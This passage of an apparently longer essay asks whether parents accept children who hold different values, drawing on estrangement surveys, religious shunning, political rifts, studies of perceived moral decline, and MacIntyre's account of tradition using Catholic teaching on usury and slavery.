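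The national figures provide little direct evidence about values. According to PsyPost, the questions covered how often the children saw and communicated with their parents and how close they felt. Fathers also probably don't disagree with their children four times as often as mothers do, so something other than disagreement must explain most of the gap between the parents.

### Who ends contact

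It matters who ended contact, because Joan could stop answering the phone even if Teresa still accepted her. In 2025 YouGov polled 4,395 American adults and let them decide for themselves whether they were estranged. 10% said they were estranged from a child and 16% from a parent.

| | People estranged from a child | People estranged from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Say they ended contact | 13% | 38% |
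| Say the other person did | 46% | 20% |
| Most common reasons | Lies or betrayal (24%), conflicting values or lifestyle (21%), fallout from divorce (20%) | Manipulative behaviour (34%), abuse (34%), lies or betrayal (31%) |
| Would consider reconciling | 70% | 35% |

The two columns describe different families, so their figures need not match, but in both the child is more often the one who breaks off contact. Similarly, none of the 191 estranged parents in *From strain to estrangement* had willingly started the break, while all 53 estranged adult children had. That split may be exaggerated, because parents who have cut off a child are probably less willing to volunteer for research. A clinician interviewed in Popular Science's *The troubling rise of family estrangement* says such parents are a minority who usually act for religious reasons or because they disapprove of a child's gender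 identity, though he admits there is no good research on them.

The person who ends contact is sometimes responding to a relative who stopped accepting them first. A father may stay in contact with his son but tell him every Sunday that his marriage is a sin, and then be surprised when the son cuts him off.

Estranged parents may also be poor judges of the cause. *Mothers' attributions for estrangement from their adult children* (2023) analyses a survey of 1,035 mothers estranged from at least one child. They tended to blame the child's mental illness or addiction, or to blame other people, such as the child's father or partner, for turning the child against them. They were less inclined to blame themselves or to accept complaints of abuse or neglect. A mother who made her daughter's girlfriend unwelcome might therefore report that the girlfriend had caused the rift. *From family estrangement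 to empowered exits* describes the same mismatch, in which children tend to point to things about the parent, including a lack of respect for the children's values.

YouGov's figure of 21% is consistent with the "strong predictor" in Gilligan's first study. Gilligan and her colleagues compared estranged children with their siblings, while YouGov recorded what people believed had gone wrong. A difference in values can make other quarrels harder to settle without anyone naming it as the cause.

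Reczek (2026), in *I talked to 68 adults who went no-contact with their families*, thinks that many of these breaks are about the family itself. Luna, 26, stopped speaking to her father because he expected his daughters to do things his way and would not treat her as a person with her own wishes. Molly's mother never acknowledged the harm she had done, though Molly had asked her to. Reczek describes a clash between two ideas of kinship. In what she calls compulsory kinship, relatives owe each other loyalty and forgiveness whatever happens. In democratised kinship, relatives have to sustain their ties through respect and support. Ohio State University's *When 'But they're your family' isn't reason enough to stay* (2026) adds that becoming parents led some people to cut ties, to protect their own children from what they had been through.

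These were differences in values, but the parents did not reject their children for their beliefs. People who hold the compulsory view of kinship think a daughter remains a daughter whatever she believes. Some also think she must therefore put up with her father however he behaves, and this drove Luna away. An unconditional tie can be hard on someone who did not choose it. But Reczek heard only from people who had cut off a relative, and their parents might have told these stories very differently.

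### Leaving a strict religion

Among American parents, 35% call it extremely or very important that their children share their faith, but the figure varies widely between groups. Pew Research Center's *70% of White evangelical parents say it's very important* puts it at 76% for parents who attend services at least weekly, 21% for those who attend less often, 53% for Black Protestants and 35% for Catholics like Teresa. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Parents Value Children Being Honest More Than Holding Similar Religious Views* (2023) shows that the question was about the kind of people parents *hope* their children will become, so a parent could answer "extremely important" and still have no thought of breaking with a child who leaves the faith.

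Parents who care most about passing on their religion are often disappointed. According to Pew Research Center, 80% of evangelical parents had teenagers who were also evangelicals, while 86% of parents with no religion had teenagers with none, and more young people change religion after leaving home. Yet Gilligan and her colleagues found that a mother's religion had almost no bearing on whether she was estranged from a child. If parents made shared religion a condition for staying in touch, very religious mothers should be estranged from far more children than other mothers are.

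Some religious groups require members to avoid people who leave. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, a panel of elders can expel a member who breaks the moral code. The community then stops socialising with that person, and so does the person's own family, according to Grendele, Bapir-Tardy and Flax (2026) in *Coping After Shunning*. The rule could affect many families, since Ransom, Monk and Heim (2021), in *Grieving the Living*, cite American data in which 66% of people brought up as Witnesses no longer belonged to the religion.

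Ransom and her colleagues interviewed six British former Jehovah's Witnesses. Sue lost her parents and both her sisters when elders expelled her at 25, days after her wedding, because they thought her husband was not free to remarry. She compared it to everyone she knew being on a plane that went down over the Atlantic, except that they were all still living their lives. Joanne's mother and daughter were both shunning her. Jo left with her daughters in 1993 and got on with her son for another eighteen years, until he and his family failed to turn up for a dinner she had cooked. She told the interviewer "he's not my son" after six years without seeing him.

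These stories are weaker evidence than they first seem that differing values can end acceptance, because two of the women had not changed their values. Sue and Joanne still believed the doctrine when the elders expelled them, Sue for her marriage and Joanne for sex outside marriage. Their families agreed with them about God but cut them off because a rule required it. Children also shunned their parents under this rule, but Sophie's eighteen-year-old daughter refused to shun her and left the religion too.

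Shunning is also partly a way of bringing people back. Gilligan's *Stretching the ties that bind* draws on a theory that groups withdraw their company and support from people who break the rules to restore stability. A parent who shuns a daughter in the hope that she will return to the congregation presumably still cares what becomes of her, and may still be glad that she exists.

Courts have had to consider whether shunning breaks family ties. An older statement by Jehovah's Witnesses says that when a man is expelled, his religious ties with his family change "but blood ties remain". The magazine Bitter Winter, which is sympathetic to the group, quotes a 1988 issue of *The Watchtower* as saying that it might be possible to have almost no contact with an expelled relative who lives elsewhere. In April 2026, Norway's highest court considered whether the state could refuse the Witnesses funding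 and registration over shunning. The Supreme Court of Norway's *Decisions to deny Jehovah's Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026) records that three of the five judges thought shunning did not put undue pressure on members to stay, partly because it did not sever family ties. The two dissenting judges stressed that people could lose contact with their families. The judges were considering members' freedom to leave, but a similar disagreement arises over family acceptance, since a mother can still think of her son as her son after they have lost everything that made the relationship worth having.

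Ransom and her colleagues found participants through acquaintances and online forums for former Witnesses, and Grendele and her colleagues recruited 21 more on Reddit and Facebook. People whose families quietly ignored the rule would have had less reason to join such forums, so nobody can tell from these interviews how often parents obey it.

### Rejecting gay and transgender children

A child's sexuality or gender is not a value. A gay son may share his parents' views on everything, including religion, except whether there is anything wrong with him. For the child, this makes rejection worse than most disagreements, because he can't end it by changing his mind.

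Family rejection of some kind is common among gay, bisexual and transgender people. *A Prospective Study Examining the Consequences of Family Rejection* reviews research in which between half and more than 70% of young people in these groups had experienced it, with higher rates among those who were transgender. *Sleep problems among sexual minorities* cites a British survey of 5,375 people in which only 46% could be open with their families about their sexuality. *LGBT+ inclusion and human rights in Thailand* describes a survey of 1,349 people in which 48% had faced discrimination within the family, such as pressure to end a relationship. The consequences can be severe. *Psychosocial challenges and coping strategies* reports interviews in Zambia, where one woman's father stopped her allowance and kept her from seeing the rest of the family, and another woman had left home at about 17.

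"Some rejection," however, can mean anything from a cruel remark to being put out of the house. According to the American review, most families are ambivalent or still learning about their child's identity, and relatively few fit either extreme. The 70% is therefore not the share of parents who no longer accept their children.

In Reczek, Stacey and Thomeer's national survey, gay, lesbian and bisexual children were no more likely than others to be estranged from their mothers. But gay and lesbian children were 86% more likely to be estranged from their fathers, and bisexual children nearly three times as likely. Perhaps fewer mothers than fathers disapprove of homosexuality, or perhaps mothers disapprove as often but stay in touch. We can't tell which from the survey. If the second explanation is right, disapproval doesn't end contact on its own, and something in the relationship outweighs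 it, as assumed in the argument about Teresa and Joan.

### Politics

Few American parents care much whether their children vote as they do, while 80% think it extremely or very important that their children accept people different from themselves. Most don't have to tolerate political differences early on, since 81% of Republican parents and 89% of Democratic parents had teenagers who leaned the same way.

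Politics still breaks families apart. Shortly after the 2024 American election, the psychologist Coleman and the pollster Johnson ran a national survey for an article in *Time*. Half of the adults surveyed were estranged from a close relative, and a fifth of those, or about one adult in ten overall, gave politics as the reason. Estrangement was much more common among people under 35. These figures cover all close relatives, so the share of parents estranged from a child over politics must be smaller. The overall estrangement rate is also higher than the 38% YouGov found.

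Reczek points out that nobody has tracked estrangement over time, so the evidence doesn't show that it is rising. Coleman and Johnson call it an epidemic, and nearly half of the political breaks had happened within the past year. But if most such breaks heal within a year or two, a survey in any year would find mostly recent ones.

In the cases Coleman and Johnson describe, the younger generation cut off contact. A retired police officer said that his son and daughter-in-law would have nothing to do with him because he supported Donald Trump, and that he could no longer see his only grandchild. The gay son of a Southern Baptist preacher had disagreed with his father for years but still respected his father's pursuit of moral purity. The son stopped speaking to him only when his father backed Trump, because he no longer saw how they could agree on anything that mattered.

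The preacher's son had put up with a disagreement about his own sexuality, which most people would consider much more personal than a vote. His opinion of his father's character seems to have changed. He had thought of his father as a good man with mistaken beliefs, and now he doubted that his father was good. Joan's unbelief never made Teresa doubt that Joan was honest and kind. If it had, it might have done much more harm.

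Two-thirds of the people in the survey thought it was wrong to end contact with a relative over politics. Just over half of those estranged for this reason wanted to reconcile to some degree, though a fifth never wanted to. Even when people end contact because they find a relative's values intolerable, many seem unhappy about it.

### Losing contact and regretting a birth

This is strong evidence that differences in values affect how parents and children get on. They can reduce closeness, and sometimes they probably end contact. But the evidence doesn't settle whether estranged parents are still glad that their children exist, because most of these researchers asked about contact, closeness, causes or the chance of making up, and never asked parents whether they wished the child had not been born.

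Estranged parents' accounts of their feelings suggest that many don't regret having had their child. *The Gendered Experience of Family Estrangement in Later Life* reports interviews with 25 estranged parents, most of whom described a chronic loss they had not chosen. People don't usually grieve for something they wish they had never had. The 70% of estranged parents who told YouGov they would consider reconciling presumably still cared about their child too. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you would consider something, and Gilligan suspects that some of the older mothers she studied did not want to reconcile.

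A parent can also feel both grief and regret. A mother could miss her son every day and still wish she had never had him, given how things ended. *Estrangement between older parents and adult children* compared 75 estranged parents aged 75 or over with 196 others, and measured their well-being, sense of purpose, depression and loneliness. Even poor results on all four would not show whether a parent regretted having the child.

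National surveys of parental regret can't fill the gap, because their questions don't cover each child separately. A mother of four who is estranged from one son after a quarrel about religion would probably say that she would have children again, whatever she felt about him, because her answer would also be about the other three. Regret about one particular child could be fairly common among estranged parents and hardly show up in these surveys.

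Estrangement also gives people a way to live with a disagreement they can't settle. The retired police officer and his son can each vote, work and bring up children in their own way, and neither has to obey the other. Parents may find it easier to be glad that a difficult child exists when they can cut off contact. People who had to live under an AI successor could not do the same if they found its values intolerable, so their position would differ from that of parents who remain glad of an estranged child.

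A better study would begin before any break, with parents whose children are about eighteen, and return to them every few years until the children were middle-aged. Researchers would ask parents and children separately what they valued, rather than rely on one's impression of the other. They would ask parents directly, naming each child, whether they were glad, all things considered, that the child was born. They might also ask whether the parent would rather have had a different child who shared their values. Few people would admit this preference to an interviewer, so the researchers could use the method from the Swiss survey of parental regret, which hides individual answers.

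The most useful comparison would be between parents estranged from a child over values and parents estranged for other reasons, such as a divorce. Losing contact takes away much of what people enjoy about having children, including grandchildren, and that alone might cause regret. If only the first group regretted having the child, values would be the more likely cause. If one parent in ten becomes estranged from a child and a fifth of those name values as the reason, researchers would need to start with about 10,000 parents to end up with 200 estranged over values, and more to allow for dropouts.

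## The recurring complaint that the young are morally worse

Few parents break with a child over values, but many people believe that the young in general are morally worse than their elders. Teresa might say, with nobody particular in mind, that young people today are selfish and don't look after each other as people did when she was a girl. If earlier generations thought the same and still had children, people seem to have been glad to have descendants despite a low opinion of their morals. How much this shows depends on whom they were complaining about and whether they were right.

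### An old complaint

In the 20s BCE, the Roman poet Horace wrote an ode that blamed Rome's troubles on neglected temples and adultery (book 3, ode 6, under the modern title *New temples, new morals*). He wrote that the men who beat Carthage were the sons of farmer-soldiers and had strict mothers. The ode ends by claiming that his parents' generation was worse than his grandparents', and that his own was worse still and "soon to bring forth offspring that is even more corrupt". He can't have based that last judgment on how those descendants behaved, because they hadn't been born yet.

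Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, written about three centuries earlier, describes young men as hot-tempered, fickle and sure that they know everything. But Aristotle also thinks they are braver and more trusting than older men, whom he finds cynical and suspicious. He is describing a stage of life and does not claim that young men had been any better in his own youth. Someone who agrees with him can expect the young to grow out of most of their faults, whereas Horace expected each generation to stay worse than the one before.

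The best-known complaint about the young that is attributed to the ancients dates from 1907. It says that children now love luxury and have bad manners, and newspapers from California to Taiwan have printed it, usually crediting Socrates. Quote Investigator (2010) traced it to the Cambridge dissertation of Kenneth John Freeman, a student who summarised in his own words what ancient Greeks had said against the young, including that they chattered before company and crossed their legs. In 1921 a magazine combined two of Freeman's passages, and a year later the *Oakland Tribune* attributed his words to Socrates. *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, by the psychologists Protzko and Schooler, quotes a complaint that Plato did attribute to Socrates, that writing would make learners forgetful.

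### What adults notice in the young

In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked American adults to compare children today with children when the adults were young. The 1,824 adults asked about respect for elders thought, on average, that children had become less respectful, and the 1,500 asked about reading thought children enjoyed it less. A much smaller group of 134 saw no overall change in children's intelligence.

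In all three samples, the adults who scored highest on a trait were the most inclined to think children had declined in it. Those with the most respect for authority thought children's respect had declined the most. Those who did best on a vocabulary test were the most likely to think children were getting less intelligent, although American children's intelligence scores had been rising. Those who recognised the most authors were the most likely to think children no longer liked books. Other traits made no such difference. For example, conservatives were no more likely than liberals to think children had stopped enjoying reading.

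Protzko and Schooler's explanation is that people who excel at something notice when others fall short, and also fill the gaps in their memories of childhood with their present selves. In a fourth study, the more participants said they enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it. But at any given level of enjoyment, participants who had actually read more remembered their friends as liking books less. This suggests that their memories reflected how they saw themselves, and not simply that they had bookish friends.

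In the fifth study, the researchers tested this by telling 1,500 adults, at random, that they were among either the best-read or the worst-read 15% of the population. Those told they were among the worst-read remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this reduced the decline they saw in children today by a tiny amount. The false feedback didn't change how participants remembered their friends. Projection is therefore probably only a small part of the explanation, and Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that they can't rule out real declines in some traits.

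Respect for elders was the only one of these traits with much connection to morality. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) reports a survey of 1,264 adults about ten traits, including whether children were "morally good". The older the participants were, the more they thought children had become less moral. Religious faith was not one of the ten traits, but if the pattern extends to it, Teresa will be especially quick to notice that the young don't pray. She may also remember her schoolfriends as more devout than they were.

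### Whether people really got worse

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents reported a decline. The result was similar for 58 questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007. Respondents made some exceptions. For example, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

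Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years on a seven-point scale. Participants in one sample gave average ratings of 5.20 for the year they were born, 4.89 for the year they turned twenty and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants perceived more total decline, but only because they were looking back over more years.

A population can become less moral because its members get worse as they age, or because good people die and worse people replace them. Only the second change concerns descendants. To separate the two, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 319 Americans to rate people who were adults in both 2005 and 2020, and then people who were adults in only one of those years. Participants' ratings of both kinds of change helped predict how much decline they saw overall. Many people who complain of moral decline are therefore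 complaining partly about their own contemporaries.

The researchers then tested whether the decline was real. They found 107 questions about current behaviour and morals that pollsters had asked more than once between 1965 and 2020, to about 4.5 million Americans in total. Some were specific, such as whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. If morals had declined steadily, the answers should have got worse, but on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

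Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the illusion comes from biases in what people see and what they remember. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, especially in the news, which makes the present look bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. If so, people should see less decline among those they know well, and little or none in the years before their own birth, which they can't remember. Both predictions held. In a sample of 387, participants' average rating was 5.13 for the year they were born and 5.14 for twenty years earlier.

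Handley-Miner and Travis M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, repeated that last study with 533 people and again found that the perceived decline began around participants' own births. Anderson (2025) replicated another of the studies with 86 usable participants, who also rated people today well below people in the year the participants were born. The replications confirm that people see a decline, but neither tested whether they are mistaken.

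The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that the perceived decline may not be an illusion. Most of the survey questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015, which may be too short a period to show a slow decline. He also notes that the share of Americans who think other people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% in fifty years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method counts this change as negligible. The year of the survey explains only about 0.8% of the variation in those answers, but people asked in the same year disagree so much that even a steady fall of fifteen points would explain no more than that. The small percentages are therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Falling trust is not clear evidence of worse behaviour either, since the same illusion could cause it.

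Alexander's more interesting objection is that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. By his count, none of the questions about current behaviour concerned sex, marriage, religion or hard work. Someone who learned in the 1940s that good people go to church and stay chaste until marriage will see a decline by 2020, because many people no longer try to live that way. This would also explain why the decline always seems to people to have begun around the time they were born. It explains less well why they think others have become less kind, though generations may also disagree about what kindness requires.

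*Bad to worse?* (Just the Social Facts, 2026) disputes the finding that Americans have reported decline at a constant rate. Its author had concluded from similar surveys that people's assessments became more negative in the 1960s, and perhaps somewhat more so afterwards. If so, people may have been responding partly to real events, since a constant bias in memory would not explain a sudden change.

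Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested how firmly people believe in a morally better past. They had 121 British and American adults talk to a language model trained only on text from before 1930, then predict its moral judgments, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband could support her. Another 119 did the same with a current model. At first, both groups thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Those who talked to the pre-1930 model then lowered their average rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 out of seven, and the perceived decline disappeared. The other group's views hardly changed.

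If twenty-odd minutes of conversation can remove a belief, it probably rested on little knowledge of the past. But a model trained on old books and newspapers is not a person from 1930, and participants may have rated the period lower because of its views about wives rather than a lack of kindness. If so, they were judging their ancestors by modern standards, much as Alexander thinks older people judge the young by old standards.

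### Two readings of the complaint

This history could mean that people can accept descendants without endorsing their values. For two thousand years people have complained that their descendants were worse than they were, yet they have kept having children and loving them. Augustus, whom Horace may have been addressing in his ode, tried to reform Roman morals by law and also encouraged couples to have at least three children.

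Some parents also make the complaint about their own children. *Adolescents and parents' perceptions of best time for sex and sexual communications* records parents in Somanya, Ghana, calling their adolescent children shameless and saying that their own generation had listened to its parents. *Integration and completion* reports interviews with older Chinese adults, including a man born in 1938 who says the young are unwilling to endure hardship and criticises his daughter for the same fault. These parents seem to want their children to behave better, which is different from wishing they had never been born.

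The history could also mean that people's acceptance of their descendants has never been seriously tested. If the decline was largely imagined, the young were about as kind and honest as their elders had been, and parents could see this in the children they lived with. Some of Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence supports this. Their participants rated the younger people in their own lives as less good than the older people who had been there fifteen years before, but by only 0.23 points, compared with 0.44 for people in general. These younger people included colleagues and neighbours, so the gap might be smaller still for participants' own children. Teresa could believe that the young are getting worse but think Joan is an exception.

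The two readings are partly compatible, because a parent's acceptance depends on what the parent believes about the child. If Teresa wrongly thought Joan was selfish and was still glad of her, she would be accepting someone whose character she did not endorse. But most people believe only in a modest decline. In the study comparing 2005 with 2020, participants rated people in 2020 about half a point lower, which was still slightly above the middle of the scale. A mother who accepts a son she thinks is a little less honest than herself might not accept a cruel one. The complaint is therefore some evidence against the idea that acceptance requires endorsement, but we can't tell from it whether values don't affect acceptance at all or matter only when they seem bad enough.

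If Alexander is right about standards, it is misleading to call the decline imaginary. Teresa is right that Joan stopped going to Mass. By their own standards, many older people were right that the young had become worse, and they accepted the young despite real departures from values they cared about deeply. Even so, they would not have had to accept a collapse in ordinary decency.

For most of history people had few reliable ways to avoid having children, so the fact that they kept having them is weaker evidence than it looks. People who can choose might have fewer children if they expect them to turn out badly, but the surveys show little sign of this. In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's samples, people without children saw more moral decline than parents did, but most of their samples showed no clear difference. Handley-Miner and Travis M. found a small difference in the opposite direction.

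To separate the readings, researchers would have to ask parents about their own children as well as about the young in general. If many parents thought a child of theirs was a worse person than they had been at the same age, but were as glad to have that child as other parents were to have theirs, that would be good evidence that acceptance doesn't need endorsement. If hardly any parents thought their own children were worse, the general complaint would be very little evidence about acceptance. Researchers would also need accounts from people outside the family, such as teachers or employers, to find out whether the children really behaved worse.

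An experiment could test more directly whether belief in moral decline affects acceptance. Researchers could show half of a group of parents the evidence that everyday behaviour has hardly changed, then ask all of them how glad they are about their children and the generation growing up. If the parents who saw the evidence believed less in decline and were gladder, people's opinion of their descendants' morals would matter to acceptance after all.

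None of this would show how parents respond to descendants who really are much worse. Sue Klebold was still glad she had had her son after he committed mass murder, but one case doesn't show how common that is. Historians could look for communities where many young people took part in something their parents thought monstrous, and where the parents left letters or diaries written at the time. These would be more useful than later memoirs, because the parents would have had less time to find excuses for their children.

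## Cultural continuity: how a tradition survives changes in its values

Teresa is a Catholic who keeps her savings in an account that pays interest. Her medieval ancestors would have considered this a sin, because the Church taught for centuries that any profit on a loan was gravely wrong. The Church now permits ordinary interest, and Teresa has never felt that this change cut her off from the Catholics who lived before it. She would say that they belonged to the same Church and that she is one of their heirs.

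Perhaps people accept descendants with different values because they can see their own culture continuing in them. This would connect Teresa even to people alive in 2200, whom she will never know and who will be barely related to her. But if a culture's values change, something else has to stay the same for it to continue, and it isn't obvious what.

### A tradition as an argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre suggested an answer in *After Virtue* (1981), where he calls a living tradition "an historically extended, socially embodied argument". Murphy, Kallenberg and Nation explain the terms in *Virtues and Practices in the Christian Tradition* (2003). The argument is historically extended because it outlasts everyone who takes part in it. It is socially embodied because people conduct it through the way they live together as well as in words, so an outsider who had never read the Bible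 could learn a lot about Christianity by watching Christians. It remains an argument because each generation has to work out again what its texts and customs require.

MacIntyre adds that the argument is partly about what the tradition is for. In a passage that Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* quotes, he gives the example of a university, whose members are always arguing about what a university ought to be. He thinks a tradition without such arguments is dying or dead, and calls it "Burkean", after the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke.

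Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because its aims, which include science, art and virtue, take many generations to achieve. This is an attractive account of why ancestors and descendants should matter to each other, but the dead and the unborn can't speak. The living have to decide what the dead wanted and what the unborn will need, and they will disagree. If the partnership's terms are fixed, Joan broke them when she left the Church. If the terms are open to argument, as MacIntyre thinks, her leaving might contribute to that argument.

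*Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* sets out how he thinks such an argument develops. At first nobody questions the tradition's texts and authorities. Then people find them inadequate in some way, and eventually they reformulate their beliefs to put this right. Sometimes the trouble is so serious that the argument stops making progress even by its own standards. A tradition survives a crisis of this kind if its members can do three things:

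1. They solve the problem, usually with the help of some new ideas.
2. They explain why the older approach could not solve it.
3. They do both while keeping a basic continuity with what people believed before.

Early Christians, for example, believed that God is one, that Jesus is divine and that Jesus is not the Father. These beliefs seem to contradict each other. According to Murphy and colleagues, fourth-century theologians borrowed ideas from Platonism to work out the doctrine of the Trinity, which let Christians keep all three. The Church's teaching on interest is a harder test of continuity, because the conclusion itself changed.

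### How the Church changed its mind about interest

The judge and historian John Noonan argued that the Catholic Church had reversed itself on several moral questions, including usury and slavery. Cardinal Avery Dulles reviewed his book in *Development or Reversal?*, published in First Things, and one of Noonan's former law clerks had discussed his earlier work in *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999). Together, the two pieces cover the main stages of the change in the Church's teaching on usury.

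| Stage | What people kept | What they rejected | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical writers | The duty to help the poor | Charging needy people interest | The rich should not profit from other people's destitution |
| Medieval theologians | The biblical ban | Any profit on a loan, whoever the borrower was | Aquinas thought that charging for the use of money meant selling the same thing twice |
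| Early modern moralists | The ban on exploiting borrowers | The idea that lending costs the lender nothing | Lenders to businesses had expenses, took risks and gave up other uses of their money |
| The Church today | The condemnation of unjust or exorbitant interest | The ban on ordinary interest | The old rule suited an economy that no longer exists |

The change meets MacIntyre's conditions fairly well. It solved the problem, since a merchant could now borrow to fit out a ship without anyone sinning. It explained that the ban had once seemed right because most borrowers had been in desperate need. It also kept the ban's original purpose. A thirteenth-century bishop brought back to life would be astonished by Teresa's savings account, but if someone took him through the steps, he would recognise the reasons as the kind he used himself, though he might still reject them.

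When members of a tradition argue about a change by asking how binding its past teachings were, both sides have to keep giving reasons that the other can recognise. This does not settle what anyone should conclude, and a sceptic could say that clever people can make any reversal look continuous. Popes, three general councils and the theologians of the time had all taught that usury was wrong, and in 1745 Benedict XIV condemned it again. In 1913 a Catholic scholar argued that this condemnation was not infallible, because the pope had addressed it only to the bishops of Italy. *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* points out that Catholics who want to relax the ban on contraception now reason in the same way. Their opponents relied on this reasoning over usury, so they can't object to it now and have to show that sex differs from lending in some way that matters.

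The Catholic Church moved from permitting slavery to prohibiting it. Popes once owned slaves, and Aquinas thought slavery was useful in a sinful world, though he held that slaves had rights to food, sleep and marriage. Later popes condemned the enslavement of American Indians and the trade in Africans without condemning slavery itself. As late as 1863, John Henry Newman, the leading Catholic thinker in England, declined to call slavery intrinsically evil. He reasoned that if it were, St Paul would have told the slave-owner Philemon to free all his slaves at once. In 1993, John Paul II called it intrinsically evil.

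Noonan sees this as an about-face. Dulles disagrees, and suspects that John Paul II would have added qualifications if pressed. Noonan's former clerk thinks Catholics had always believed slaves were made in the image of God, but assumed that owning people was compatible with this. Experience of slavery at its worst, in the United States, proved the assumption false.

Whichever of them is right, all three feel obliged to explain how the Church's earlier teaching on slavery relates to its present one. This suggests that an argument remains the same one, even when its conclusion changes, if the later participants know what the earlier ones thought and feel obliged to explain why they no longer agree. An argument can pass this test after a complete reversal, but it fails if people have forgotten the earlier reasons or silenced those who held them.

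Joan could pass it, because she knows what her mother believes and can say exactly why she doesn't believe it. But in a later book MacIntyre counts people who reject a tradition's fundamental agreements as its external critics, which would put Joan outside Catholicism. She and her mother are both still part of the wider European argument about how to live. The philosopher Avner de-Shalit, who also thinks a community can span generations, requires its members to share enough of a moral outlook to keep debating. Without some such limit, we could describe a tradition broadly enough to count almost any descendant as continuing it.

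### The chain and the remainder

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a person can be linked to their earlier self, and the distinction is also useful for understanding traditions. Memories, beliefs and intentions that carry over connect the person directly to their earlier self. An overlapping chain of these direct connections can also link them, even if no single connection spans the whole period. For example, a woman of ninety may remember nothing of being ten, but she may remember being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered being ten.

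Suppose that each generation keeps 90% of its parents' commitments and replaces the rest. The share of the original commitments that remains is 81% after two generations, about 35% after ten and about 7% after twenty-five, or roughly 750 years. Parents and children always share most of their commitments, so nobody has to live with someone whose values seem foreign, but the first and last generations have almost nothing in common. At this rate, culture still fades much more slowly than genetic relatedness, which falls to about 0.1% in ten generations.

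These figures are based on the assumption that every commitment is equally easy to drop. If three in ten were so basic that nobody ever gave them up, and parents and children still agreed on 90% of all commitments, then about 45% would remain after ten generations and 31% after twenty-five. A small permanent core would therefore greatly increase how much remote descendants share with their ancestors, although parents and children would hardly notice it.

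Most people seem to want their descendants' values to develop from their own by small steps, and also want some of their own values to survive. If Teresa's descendants enjoyed watching executions after twenty-five generations, hardly anyone would be reassured to hear that no single generation had changed very much. Shared values are not enough without a connection between the generations. If people on a distant planet happened to share 35% of Teresa's commitments, she might be delighted to learn of them, but she would not think that they were carrying on anything of hers.

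People may judge continuity differently when they look back than when they look ahead. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson tells the philosopher Agnes Callard about a classroom question involving a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People divide about evenly when asked beforehand whether the copy will be them, but when asked to imagine that they have just stepped out, everyone says that the person who went in was them. Hanson thinks people treat history the same way, embracing the changes that led to them and recoiling from future ones.

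Callard replies that this makes sense, because people looking back know much more about what happened. But their judgment is unreliable for the reason Carlsmith gave about created beings. People at the end of a chain of changes will tend to approve of it, even if they enjoy executions.

The percentages also don't show why each generation dropped the commitments it did. A people can lose a tenth of its commitments because the children found better reasons to hold different ones, because they lost interest, or because soldiers burned the books. The percentage is the same in all three cases, but the children continued their parents' argument about what to value only in the first.

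### Why the living need later generations

Descendants have ties to their ancestors, and Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the living also depend on people who do not exist yet. He borrows a situation from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which women stop conceiving and everyone realises that the youngest people alive will be the last. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks that many of the things people do would come to seem pointless. Someone looking for a cancer cure that was fifty years away would have an obvious reason to stop, and Scheffler expects that many activities with no such obvious link to the future would seem pointless too.

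Callard finds the prospect of humanity ending more horrifying than her own death, but she worries that if lives have meaning only because others come later, humanity is a pyramid scheme. There will be a last generation some day, and its lives would be meaningless. The generation before would then have depended on meaningless lives for its own meaning, and so on back to us. Hanson replies that people might want humanity to last long enough to build something grand, in which case a long enough history would satisfy them even though it ended. He also predicts that the last generation would be sad but would go on living decently. Callard's worry becomes manageable if we apply her own distinction between thinking that something is wonderful and there should be more of it, and thinking that it is worthless unless something follows. If Scheffler's view requires only the first thought, the last generation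 would lose a great deal but not everything.

Different projects require later people to value different things. The cancer researcher needs patients and doctors, whether or not they go to Mass. Hanson imagines a grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations, and who needs a child willing to sell groceries. Other people want only for someone to exist after them. Hanson says he would take comfort from knowing that an alien civilisation would outlive humanity, though he would still feel some allegiance to humanity.

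Burke's partnership suggests a stronger claim, that descendants matter because they can finish what we began, but this reason fails when their values differ most from ours. The masons who laid the foundations of a cathedral knew they would never see the roof, and they relied on other people to build it. The grocer's daughter who goes into software will not finish what he began. Most fathers in his position would be disappointed about the shop but still glad to have her, so she must matter to him for some other reason as well.

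MacIntyre's account reduces this difficulty, because he thinks that activities such as painting and physics have no fixed goal. People revise the goal as they get better at the activity. Einstein continued Newton's work by showing that part of it was wrong. Similarly, a descendant might continue a project of ours by changing its purpose. But the more freely we allow the purpose to change, the less it means to say that anybody has finished what we started. Callard points out that we gave up things the ancients cared about deeply, such as small communities and the expectation that every man would fight in a war, and gained things they could not have imagined. Hanson answers that we don't know whether the ancients would have counted these new things as gains.

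### Converts, immigrants and conquered peoples

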